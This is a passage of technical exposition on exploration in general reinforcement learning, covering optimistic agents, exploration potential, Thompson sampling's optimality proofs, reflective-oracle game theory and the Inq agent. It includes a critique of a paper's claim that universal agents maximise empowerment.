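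The gap can be large only shortly before a disappointment, when the false prediction lies within the effective horizon. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, show that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ at no more than

$$(N-1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For 10 environments, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about 270 steps. The later version of BayesExp had a limit of 720 million for the same numbers, but it also covered environments that involve chance.

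A limit that grows with $N$ is still high if the list is long. Sunehag and Hutter improve it for environments built from "laws", each of which predicts only some features of the next observation. Suppose every observation consists of 20 on/off features that never change. There are more than a million such environments but only 40 laws, such as "feature 7 is always on" and "feature 7 is always off". If the agent eliminates laws instead of whole environments, the limit on contradictions drops from over a million to 20. The method requires that the laws making up an environment never contradict each other.

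### When AIXI is optimistic enough

A similar argument shows when a Bayes-optimal agent explores enough. By on-policy convergence, its estimate $V^*_{\xi}$ of what it will get becomes correct. If that estimate is also never below the best possible value in the true environment, at least from some step onwards, then

$$V^{\pi^*_{\xi}}_{\mu} \approx V^{*}_{\xi} \ge V^{*}_{\mu}$$

and the value gap goes to zero. Sunehag and Hutter prove this with probability 1.

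In one example, an agent starts on the first of six squares in a row, where the reward is 0. The next four squares give $-1$ each, and the last gives either $+1$ or $-1$, which the agent considers equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk has a negative expected value, since the agent may have to walk all the way back. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore stays on the first square, even if the last square gives $+1$ and walking there would give a higher return. Adding a third hypothesis, under which the last square gives a very large reward, can change this. If that hypothesis has a prior probability of 1%, a reward of 24 is enough to make the agent set out. Even if the extra hypothesis is false, the agent then finds out which of the other two is true.

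This remedy cannot work for every computable environment at once. If some prior kept the mixture optimistic about all of them, AIXI with that prior would be strongly asymptotically optimal, which Orseau's theorem rules out.

Sunehag and Hutter also consider an agent with several universal priors, based for example on different programming languages. The agent acts on whichever prior gives the highest value, so only one prior has to be optimistic at any given time. The two researchers think this reduces the problem of choosing a language but doesn't fully solve it.

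### Environments that involve chance

A stochastic hypothesis may never give the history a probability of exactly zero, so the agent needs another test. Write $\nu(h_{<t})$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions. *Optimistic Agents Are Asymptotically Optimal* keeps $\nu$ only as long as

$$\frac{\nu(h_{<t})}{\max_{\tilde\nu}\tilde\nu(h_{<t})} \ge z$$

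for a threshold $z$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 0.01$, the agent drops a hypothesis once some other hypothesis explains the history more than a hundred times better. If an arm pays half the time and the agent's favourite hypothesis says 60%, this takes roughly 230 pulls.

Bad luck can also eliminate the truth. However, if $\mu$ is the true environment, the chance that a given rival ever gives the history $1/z$ times as much probability as $\mu$ does is at most $z$. With $N-1$ rivals, the agent therefore keeps $\mu$ forever with probability at least

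$$1 - z\,(N-1)$$

When adding a bonus works, every false hypothesis eventually either fails the test or makes the same predictions as $\mu$ about the results of the agent's own policy. The agent's optimistic estimate then becomes correct, and its value gap goes to zero.

For 10 hypotheses and $z = 0.01$, the guarantee holds with probability at least 91%. Lowering $z$ to 0.0001 raises this bound to 99.9%, but the agent then needs about 450 pulls to drop the false hypothesis about the arm. The guarantee is slightly weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap to close with probability 1.

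### Too many ways to be hopeful

The formula gives no guarantee for an infinite list, since $z(N-1)$ is then infinite. An optimist can in fact fail with such a list, as the arm B that may improve shows. For every step $T$, there is a hypothesis under which B starts giving a reward of 1 at step $T$. An optimist that considers all of them pulls B at step 1 and gets 0. This eliminates one hypothesis, but under another B starts giving 1 at step 2, so the agent pulls B again. If B never improves, the agent pulls it forever and never collects the 0.5 available from A, so its gap is 0.5 at every step. The Bayes-optimal agent fails in this kind of environment for the opposite reason: it stops testing B.

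An infinite class of hypotheses is called compact if finitely many of them can approximate all the others to any desired accuracy. One example is the class of all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. The agent can handle such a class by running the finite method on the representative hypotheses and accepting a small permanent gap from optimal performance. *Optimistic Agents Are Asymptotically Optimal* also describes a more demanding version that closes the gap.

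The computable environments don't form a compact class. Any two hypotheses about when B improves make opposite predictions about a pull of B between their two dates, so no finite selection can represent them all. Lattimore and colleagues' result for a different agent has the same limitation. They bound the number of bad steps for compact classes, and note that no agent has a single finite bound that holds for all computable environments.

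Sunehag and Hutter cover a countable class by introducing its hypotheses slowly. The agent begins with a few and adds the next one on the list only when the number of contradictions so far is below a budget $N(t)$. It also never considers more than $N(t)$ hypotheses in total. If the budget grows without limit but more slowly than $t$, the agent eventually considers every hypothesis, and the fraction of time it spends making errors tends to zero.

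With a budget of $\sqrt{t}$, for example, contradictions account for at most 1,000 of the first million steps. But if the true environment is number 10,000 on the list, the agent cannot consider it before step 100 million. A faster-growing budget would let the agent consider it sooner but allow more errors afterwards.

This agent is weakly asymptotically optimal for any countable list of deterministic environments. Sunehag and Hutter prove this formally for an agent that maximises only the next reward, and explain that a longer horizon adds a limited number of errors for each new hypothesis. They left the stochastic case open because they could not bound how long a new hypothesis would keep disagreeing with the old ones. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) covers countable stochastic classes by drawing the hypothesis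 at random instead of choosing the most favourable.

### Is it rational to be optimistic?

BayesExp can spend time on options that could not possibly be the best. Sunehag and Hutter object to this with an example in which one option has a value between 0 and 0.3, and another between 0.7 and 0.8. The first is more uncertain, but even its best case is worse than the second's worst case, so there is no reason to try it. An optimistic agent would never try it, but would try a third option with a value between 0.2 and 0.85, because that one might be the best.

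They make the same objection to MERL, the agent of Lattimore and colleagues. MERL finds the policy whose predicted value differs most across its remaining hypotheses, and follows it for a whole horizon if the difference is large enough. It then compares the reward it received with the highest and lowest predictions, and drops a hypothesis whose accumulated errors are too large to be due to chance. These running totals serve the same purpose as visit counts in a finite Markov decision process. MERL has a proven limit on bad steps that grows only slightly faster than the number of hypotheses. Sunehag and Hutter combined MERL's test with optimistic choices, but could prove a matching limit only for an agent that considers just the next reward.

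Sunehag and Hutter's defence of optimism starts from bets. Under the classical axioms of rational choice, an agent that strictly prefers to accept a bet must reject the opposite bet, and this leads to a single set of probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter relax this rule and let the agent accept either side. Suppose it thinks that the probability of heads is 40% or 60%, and someone offers an even bet. It would bet on heads, because that pays off on average if the probability is 60%, and it would also bet on tails, because that pays off on average if the probability is 40%. Taking both bets at once would be pointless, but the agent makes one decision at a time, and it may see the outcome only if it bets. They consider this weaker standard suitable for agents that can't plan their whole future in advance.

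### Information as a goal, a bonus or a trigger

Information gain can also serve as a bonus. It replaces the count and needs no repeated states. The agent then maximises

$$r_t + \lambda\,\mathrm{IG}_t$$

where $\lambda$ is the reward that one bit is worth. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, notes that practical systems usually use information gain and related measures in this way.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the two other uses in a common notation: as the only goal of a knowledge-seeking agent, and as the trigger for exploration in BayesExp. Both agents come with proofs for general environments.

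Adding a bonus with a fixed weight does not have a comparable guarantee for all countable classes. In the earlier example of the arm that may improve, the agent has only about 0.024 bits left to learn after a failed trial at step 1,000. With $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, all future bonuses together can add at most 0.0024 to the value of another trial, while the trial itself lowers the expected value by almost 0.05. The agent therefore never tests B again, and if B improves later, the agent has the same permanent gap as one without a bonus. A larger $\lambda$ only postpones this, because each failed trial leaves less to learn.

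BayesExp avoids the problem by lowering its threshold over time. Increasing the bonus's weight over time might have the same effect, but one would then have to prove that the bonus did not outweigh the reward too often.

### Counting only the uncertainty that matters

Information gain gives every bit equal weight, whether or not it could help the agent collect reward. Leike gives the example of three arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and $-1$ and equally noisy payoffs. Pulling any arm is equally informative, so an agent that maximises information gain keeps pulling the third arm long after it is clearly the worst. The number of these pulls grows linearly with time, when logarithmic growth would be enough.

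Leike's alternative, exploration potential, measures uncertainty in units of reward:

$$\mathrm{EP}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\left|V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - \hat V^{\pi^*_{\nu}}(h_{<t})\right|$$

Here $\pi^*_\nu$ is the policy that would be best if $\nu$ were true, and $\hat V$ is the agent's estimate of a policy's value, for instance its value under the Bayesian mixture. For each hypothesis, the formula measures how far the value of its best policy under that hypothesis is from the agent's estimate, then averages these differences over the hypotheses.

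In the earlier example, arm A gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B either always gives 1, with probability $p$, or always gives 0. If B is good, always pulling it has value 1, but the agent estimates that value as $p$, a difference of $1-p$. If B is bad, the best policy is to pull A, whose value the agent already estimates correctly, so the difference is zero. The exploration potential is therefore $p(1-p)$, or 0.0475 at $p = 5\%$. It stays at that level while the agent pulls only A, and drops to zero after one pull of B. An unknown serial number that affects nothing else contributes zero, because knowing it would not change the value of any policy.

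Exploration potential also limits what the agent can lose by exploiting. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that looks best to the agent, and $\hat V^*$ the value it expects from $\hat\pi$. Then

$$V^*_{\mu} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\mu} \;\le\; \left(\hat V^{*} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\mu}\right) + \frac{\mathrm{EP}(h_{<t})}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}$$

The first term on the right is the agent's error about the policy it follows. This error goes to zero by on-policy convergence once the agent settles on $\hat\pi$. If the exploration potential goes to zero as well, so does the value gap. An agent can therefore explore until the potential is small and gradually switch to exploiting.

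Leike summarises his results by saying that an agent learns to act optimally if and only if its exploration potential goes to zero, but the theorems behind this have conditions. Driving the potential to zero is enough only if the agent also phases out its exploration. The converse, for optimality in mean, assumes that in every environment, any policy that comes close to the best value also comes to behave like the best policy. Without this assumption, an agent could act almost optimally and still have a positive exploration potential, because a quite different policy might be nearly as good.

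Leike tested the idea in 2016 on a bandit whose four arms paid 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The MinEP algorithm always chose the arm expected to reduce exploration potential the most. It had lower regret than UCB1 after 10,000 steps, but did worse than Thompson sampling and a refined confidence-bound method that was given the length of the experiment in advance. MinEP did well for a method that isn't designed to maximise reward, because reducing exploration potential means concentrating on the most promising arms. Leike warned that MinEP is generally a poor way to collect reward in more complex environments, and left open whether it is the most efficient way to explore.

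### The empowerment proposal

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that a universal agent may already contain a suitable bonus in the form of empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. Formally, empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's next $k$ actions and their outcome, which is the most bits the outcome can reveal about those actions. It is 2 bits if four actions lead to four distinguishable outcomes, and zero if all four lead to the same outcome.

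Their starting point is Self-AIXI, a universal agent from 2023 that learns to predict its own actions and uses these predictions in place of AIXI's exhaustive planning. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term that penalises the difference between AIXI's policy $\pi^*$ and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, $\zeta$. They then take a standard approximation of empowerment, substitute the two policies for the probability distributions in it, and obtain

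$$\text{variational empowerment} = -\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i\right) + \text{mutual information}$$

with an average over possible futures in the first term and the best available $\zeta$. As Self-AIXI's predictions of itself approach AIXI's policy, the divergence goes to zero. They conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment, and that they may therefore seek power out of curiosity as well as for the sake of reward.

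The conclusion doesn't follow from the equation, because reducing the divergence makes the approximation more accurate without increasing the mutual information, which is the part that measures control. In the two-armed example with $p = 5\%$, AIXI always pulls A. A Self-AIXI that predicts this perfectly has zero divergence, which maximises the supposed exploration bonus, but it never tries B. Since its actions never vary, the mutual information between its actions and its observations is zero.

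The substitution is questionable too. One of the distributions that Hayashi and Takahashi replace with AIXI's policy is the probability of the actions given the later history. But their histories include the actions, so the later history already specifies what the agent did. They also say in their appendix that when AIXI's policy is deterministic, the new term can be the same for every action. In that case, it doesn't affect what the agent does.

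Their convergence result concerns the value under the agent's own mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\right] \to 0$$

where $\pi_S$ is Self-AIXI's policy. It assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses and that AIXI's policy is among those Self-AIXI considers. Hayashi and Takahashi also assume unlimited computation and a workable approximation of empowerment, and they report no experiments. Even under these assumptions, the result shows only that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI by AIXI's own estimate. Asymptotic optimality would require the gap to $V^*_{\mu}$, the best value in the true environment, to close.

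Hayashi and Takahashi state that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives a positive prior probability. Orseau's theorem contradicts this, so an agent that converges to AIXI's behaviour can still stop exploring too early.

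## How does acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis produce exploration?

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it cannot rule out, and if the list of hypotheses is infinite, it may never run out of favourable ones to try. With Thompson sampling, the agent instead draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, picking each with the probability it assigns to it, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

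In the first two-armed example, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries arm B if it thinks B has only a 5% chance of being the better arm. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws the hypothesis that B is better one time in 20 on average. It then pulls B, and that first pull reveals which arm is better. Pulling A doesn't change its beliefs, so until it tries B, each draw has a 5% chance of leading it to do so. After 14 draws, it is more likely than not to have tried B, and with probability 1 it tries B eventually.

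Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, distinguish the two agents by what they average. A Bayes-optimal agent averages the environments and seeks the best policy under that average, whereas a Thompson sampler averages the policies, using each hypothesis's optimal policy in proportion to that hypothesis's posterior probability. Here, the Thompson sampler spends about 95% of its time on A and 5% on B until it learns the truth.

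### Draw, commit, repeat

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for bandits, where it means pulling each arm with the probability that it is best. Malcolm Strens applied it to Markov decision processes in 2000, and Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun extended it to general environments in 2010. Ortega and Braun's agent draws a new hypothesis at every step, and they proved that its action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy. But their proof requires a finite list of hypotheses and two further assumptions, which Leike and colleagues call "arguably quite strong".

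The 2016 version by Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter works with any countable list. The designer chooses a sequence $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero, and at step $t$ the agent does the following:

1. It draws an environment $\rho$ from its current posterior, $w(\cdot \mid h_{<t})$.
2. It follows $\pi^*_\rho$, the optimal policy for $\rho$, for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, the effective horizon for $\varepsilon_t$.

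The agent then draws a new hypothesis from the updated posterior. Strens proposed keeping each hypothesis for about as long as the agent needs to plan ahead.

Keeping the hypothesis matters when an experiment takes several steps. Suppose three downs in a row would unlock a better reward, and the agent gives this possibility a probability of 1%. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would have to draw the same unlikely one three times in a row, which has a one-in-a-million chance. An agent that keeps its hypothesis for a whole phase needs to draw it only once, which happens about once every 100 phases.

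Thompson sampling can also discover that an arm has improved. In the earlier example, the Bayes-optimal agent stopped trying B after a failed trial at step 100, which left a 1/103 chance that B would ever improve. If B does improve at step 1,000, a Thompson sampler then has a nearly 0.9% chance at each draw of picking a hypothesis on which B has already improved, and this chance slowly rises towards 1/103. With phases of 22 steps, it discovers the improvement after roughly 110 draws, or 2,400 steps. If B never improves, each failed trial makes the next one less likely, but the trials never stop.

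A dogmatic prior also cannot keep the agent on a bad policy forever. If the prior gives a 99% probability to punishment for the first deviation, the agent still draws a hypothesis without the punishment about once in every 100 draws. If a different policy is optimal under that hypothesis, the agent deviates and finds out whether it is punished.

### Good, overestimating and underestimating hypotheses

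Leike explains why this works by sorting the hypotheses into three groups. A good hypothesis is one whose optimal policy is also close to optimal in the true environment. An overestimating hypothesis predicts more reward than any policy can get in that environment, and an underestimating hypothesis predicts less than the best policy can get there.

Suppose there are three arms. Arm A is known to give 0.5, while in truth B gives 0.8 and C gives 0. The agent has three hypotheses:

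| Hypothesis | Prior | B gives | C gives | The agent pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (the truth) | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | B |
| Overestimating | 30% | 0 | 1 | C |
| Underestimating | 60% | 0 | 0 | A |

If the agent draws the overestimating hypothesis, it pulls C, gets 0 instead of 1 and rules the hypothesis out. If it draws the underestimating hypothesis, it pulls A and gets the 0.5 it expected, so it learns nothing. An agent that always acted on this hypothesis would never discover its mistake. But every draw has at least a 10% chance of selecting the true hypothesis, in which case the agent pulls B and the reward of 0.8 eliminates both false hypotheses.

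When the agent acts on a hypothesis that overestimates reward, it receives less than predicted, which is evidence against that hypothesis. A hypothesis that underestimates reward can remain plausible until the agent acts on a good hypothesis and receives more than the underestimate predicted. The true environment is one such good hypothesis, and its posterior probability does not go to zero, so the agent continues to have a chance of drawing it and correcting the underestimate.

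However, a Thompson sampler does not run every useful experiment. Suppose that one of 100 arms gives 1 and the rest give 0, and that the agent can spend one step reading a panel that shows which arm is right. Under each hypothesis, the best policy is to go straight to the right arm, because reading the panel would waste a step. The agent therefore never reads it, and tries about 50 arms on average before finding the right one. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári pointed out in 2017 that optimistic agents share this weakness. They described a bandit in which the most efficient exploration includes pulling arms that are clearly not the best.

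### From rewards to forecasts: the proof

Leike considers the argument from the three groups fairly easy to make rigorous for deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, and it is harder to say how much the agent learns from following a bad policy. The actual proof therefore compares the hypotheses' forecasts and measures their disagreement by total variation distance, written $D$, as the later version of BayesExp does.

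The proof first shows that, under the mixture, the expected next value of each posterior weight equals its current value, so the weights converge with probability 1. As before, the weight of the true environment $\mu$ stays above some positive number. After some time, a finite set of hypotheses that includes $\mu$ holds almost all the posterior probability, and each hypothesis in the set keeps a weight of at least some $w_{\min} > 0$.

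These surviving hypotheses must come to agree about the agent's own behaviour. Write $\pi_T$ for the Thompson sampling policy. By on-policy convergence, the mixture's forecasts under $\pi_T$ become correct, and the average disagreement

$$\sum_{\rho} w(\rho \mid h_{<t})\,D\!\left(\rho^{\pi_T}, \xi^{\pi_T}\right)$$

goes to zero in expectation. A hypothesis that keeps a weight of at least $w_{\min}$ cannot go on disagreeing noticeably with the mixture, or the sum would stay too large.

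Up to this point, the argument would work for any policy. What is special about $\pi_T$ is that it gives the agent a real chance of following the optimal policy of every surviving hypothesis. The agent draws a given survivor $\nu$ in two successive phases with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. If two survivors disagreed about the results of $\nu$'s policy, they would therefore also disagree about $\pi_T$, by at least $w_{\min}^2$ times as much:

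$$D\!\left(\mu^{\pi^*_\nu}, \rho^{\pi^*_\nu}\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_{\min}^2}\,D\!\left(\mu^{\pi_T}, \rho^{\pi_T}\right)$$

The proof needs two phases because a horizon that starts in the middle of one phase extends into the next. If $w_{\min}$ is 0.1 and two surviving hypotheses differ by at most 0.0001 on $\pi_T$, they differ by at most 0.01 on each surviving hypothesis's optimal policy. The Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee because it may never follow the other policies.

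Now suppose that the agent draws $\rho$, and that $\rho$ and $\mu$ differ by at most $\eta$ about the value of either one's optimal policy. Then

$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho + \eta \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho + \eta \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu + 2\eta$$

The first inequality holds because the truly optimal policy does almost as well in $\rho$ as in the true environment. The second holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The last holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ does almost as well in the true environment as in $\rho$. The agent's policy is therefore within $2\eta$ of optimal. As time passes, both $\eta$ and the probability of drawing a hypothesis outside the surviving set can be made as small as desired.

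The agent doesn't need to identify the true environment for this. Its posterior can stay split forever among hypotheses that predict the same results for every action the agent might take.

### What the theorem guarantees

For every environment $\mu$ on a countable list, as long as the prior gives each environment on the list a positive weight, Leike and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_T}_{\mu}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \to 0$$

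Thompson sampling is therefore asymptotically optimal in mean. The theorem does not establish how fast the expected gap shrinks, and Leike and colleagues doubt that a concrete rate is possible for such large classes.

Unlike the result for BayesExp, the theorem holds however fast the effective horizon grows. It even covers the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, for which no deterministic policy is asymptotically optimal.

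### Why the gap does not close for certain

Leike and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling can fail to be strongly asymptotically optimal. In their example, the agent can stay in a starting state and collect 1/2 per step, or take action α to move to a second state. If it takes α again there, it spends another step without reward before it can return to the start. This detour is always useless in the environment $\nu_\infty$, but in $\nu_k$ it leads to a better reward from step $k$ onwards.

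Suppose that $\nu_\infty$ is true. An agent that has not made the full detour since step $k$ has no evidence against $\nu_k$, so $\nu_k$ keeps at least its prior weight. The agent therefore eventually draws $\nu_k$ or another hypothesis that recommends the detour. With probability 1, it draws such hypotheses infinitely often.

After the first α, the best policy in $\nu_\infty$ is to turn back, which gives reward 0 for one step and then 1/2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this has value $0.9/2 = 0.45$. But the agent is still acting on its hypothesis, so it takes α again and gets no reward for at least two steps. Its value is therefore at most $0.9^2/2 = 0.405$. The gap is at least 0.045, and a gap of this size recurs forever.

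The same problem arose earlier for policies that start a run of downs at random but always finish it. At any late step, the agent is unlikely to be in the middle of a detour, so its expected gap still goes to zero. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new hypothesis at every step could restore strong optimality under strong assumptions about the discount function, but Leike considers this very inefficient in practice.

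### Is Thompson sampling weakly optimal?

Some later papers describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the 2016 paper and Leike's thesis from the end of that year leave the question open. The shorter 2017 account claims only optimality in mean.

Weak optimality cannot hold for every discount function. The second pair of up/down environments, with discount weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, shows this. Suppose the true environment is $\mu$, in which nothing ever improves. The only other hypotheses are $\nu_T$, the versions of $\nu$ that change at some step $T$, in which a long enough run of downs unlocks the better reward.

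Until the agent has made a complete run that began after step $T$, the weight of $\nu_T$ stays at or above its prior value. The agent therefore keeps drawing such hypotheses and, with probability 1, makes infinitely many complete runs. Once $\varepsilon_t$ is below 1/2, each phase is longer than all the steps before it, so an agent that starts a run at the beginning of a phase will finish it. By the earlier calculation, the average gap at the end of such a run is at least 1/64. This happens infinitely often, so Thompson sampling is not weakly optimal here, even though it is optimal in mean.

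This argument fails under geometric discounting, because a phase can then be a tiny fraction of the agent's life. In the example of the arm that may improve, after a failed trial at step $k$ the agent needs more than $k$ further draws, on average, before it tries B again. Trials take up a vanishing share of its time, and the agent is weakly optimal. But one example does not establish weak optimality for all countable classes, even with geometric discounting.

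### When the environment contains other learners

The theorem assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list. If several agents learn at the same time, each agent's environment includes the others, so its list must include them too. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem in 1993 for Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever. They proved that the players come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy, if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a "grain of truth".

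This condition is hard to satisfy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed step, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. The best response to this belief is a policy of the same kind, so the players' beliefs can be consistent. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the policies they consider. Adding that response changes the problem again.

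Reflective oracles, introduced by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano in 2015, provided a solution. A program can query such an oracle about whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some number $p$, even if that other program also queries the oracle. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle answers at random. This avoids a contradiction when a program queries whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then does the opposite, because the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answer. The class of environments that programs can generate with the help of one such oracle includes every computable environment, as well as environments that contain agents reasoning about this same class.

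Leike's thesis applies the Thompson sampling theorem to this class. An agent whose value gap is below $\varepsilon$ is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response, meaning that no other policy would gain it $\varepsilon$ or more against the others' policies. If all the agents are Thompson samplers over the class, each agent's probability of playing an $\varepsilon$-best response goes to 1, so together they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game. This holds even if they don't know the rules at first, discount the future differently and draw new hypotheses at different times.

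Matching pennies shows why this exploration matters. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match, the second if they differ. Two Bayes-optimal agents that do not know the game can get stuck if they have suitable dogmatic priors. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the time. Either could win every time by changing its policy, but each wrongly expects to be punished for deviating.

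Two Thompson samplers would not stay in this situation. An agent that tosses its coin fairly wins half the time whatever its opponent does, so an agent playing an $\varepsilon$-best response has a value above $1/2 - \varepsilon$. The two agents' values sum to 1, so neither can have more than $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Both must choose almost at random most of the time, or the opponent could exploit the pattern.

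Thompson samplers may reach a poor equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting forever is also a Nash equilibrium, and Leike notes that Thompson samplers may end up there, depending on their priors and random draws. They also may not learn good responses to situations that never arise.

### Later work on grains of truth

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) return to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which they say the earlier work did not fully solve. They construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs about the class. In a known, computable, infinitely repeated game, Bayes-optimal players with these beliefs eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players need no extra exploration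 for this, because they know the rules and see each other's moves.

This may seem to conflict with a 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. Foster and Young showed that almost any small random change to the rewards destroys this balance, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's answers also affect the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

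For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues still rely on Thompson sampling, but they also require that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that a program with access to the oracle can calculate them to any desired precision. The weights of the usual universal prior may sum to less than 1, so an agent that tried to draw from it might get no hypothesis and therefore have no policy. They also find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, except in special cases such as members of a common culture.

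Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates because the payoff is 3/4 for mutual cooperation and 1/4 for mutual defection. In a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, both would defect.

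These agents are Bayesian planners rather than Thompson samplers, and they converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions relate to the actions of others. This condition is weaker than a best response to the true environment, because an agent can meet it while holding a false belief about an action it never takes.

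## Can an agent be certain to converge while it goes on exploring?

Thompson sampling can fail to be strongly asymptotically optimal because the agent acts on each sampled hypothesis for a whole horizon. When it draws a bad one, it is sure to lose reward for several steps, so the gap between its value and the optimal value keeps reappearing. BayesExp has the same problem during its exploration phases. When Lattimore and Hutter defined strong asymptotic optimality, they wrote that an agent with this property "must eventually stop exploring".

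No deterministic policy is strongly optimal over all computable environments, because none can escape this conflict. A random policy can escape it because its probability of exploring can fall to zero while it still explores infinitely often, as in the tests of arm B at a rate of $1/t$. The value gap depends on that probability, so the gap can close even though the tests never end.

Deciding how fast the probability should fall is harder. For any schedule fixed in advance, some environment offers its opportunities only at steps when the agent hardly ever explores. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter avoided this problem with Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), an agent whose probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn instead of on how long it has been running. Their paper, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*,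 proves that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, if its effective horizon is bounded. Nobody had known whether any policy could achieve this.

### Expeditions of every length

At each step, Inq takes either the Bayes-optimal action or one action from an expedition. An expedition is the $m$-step plan with the greatest expected information gain, calculated from the point where it begins. The plan includes a response to anything that might happen along the way. For example, a two-step expedition might be to press a button, then look left if a light comes on and right if it doesn't.

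Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$. It considers those that begin now and also those that began up to $m-1$ steps ago and so have at least one action left. If an $m$-step expedition began $k$ steps ago, Inq takes its next action with probability

$$p_t(m,k) = \min\{c_m,\; \eta\,G_{m,k}\}, \qquad\text{where}\quad c_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the expected information gain of the whole expedition at the moment it began, and $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. Inq can still follow an earlier expedition even if it did not take that expedition's previous actions, because the plan covers every possible history.

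The number $c_m$ is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1:

| Length $m$ | Cap for each expedition | Possible starting points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | 10 | 1/110 |

For length $m$, the total is $\frac{1}{m(m+1)}$, which equals $\frac1m - \frac1{m+1}$. The sum over all lengths is therefore

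$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\right)+\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac14\right)+\dots = 1$$

An agent with a lot to learn may therefore explore almost all the time. It spends at most half its steps on one-step expeditions and at most a tenth on expeditions of ten steps or more.

Once the expected gain is small, the other term in the formula determines how likely Inq is to explore. In the earlier environment, where playing down can unlock a better reward only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, suppose that Inq gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that the opportunity is already open. Playing down at the next special step would settle this, for an expected gain of 0.29 bits. With $\eta = 1$, Inq therefore plays down there with a probability of at least 28%, whether that is step 1,024 or step one billion. If it lets the opportunity pass, it learns nothing that would lower the expected gain,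 so it is at least as likely to explore at the next special step. Its chance of missing ten special steps in a row is less than 4%. An agent that explores at rate $1/t$ will probably miss every special step from 1,024 onwards.

### Why Inq never commits to an expedition

Inq makes a new random choice at every step, even in the middle of an expedition. To follow a three-step expedition from start to finish, it has to draw that expedition three times in a row. The chance of this is at most

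$$\left(\frac1{36}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{46{,}656}$$

or about 1 in 47,000. For a ten-step expedition, the chance is at most about one in $10^{30}$.

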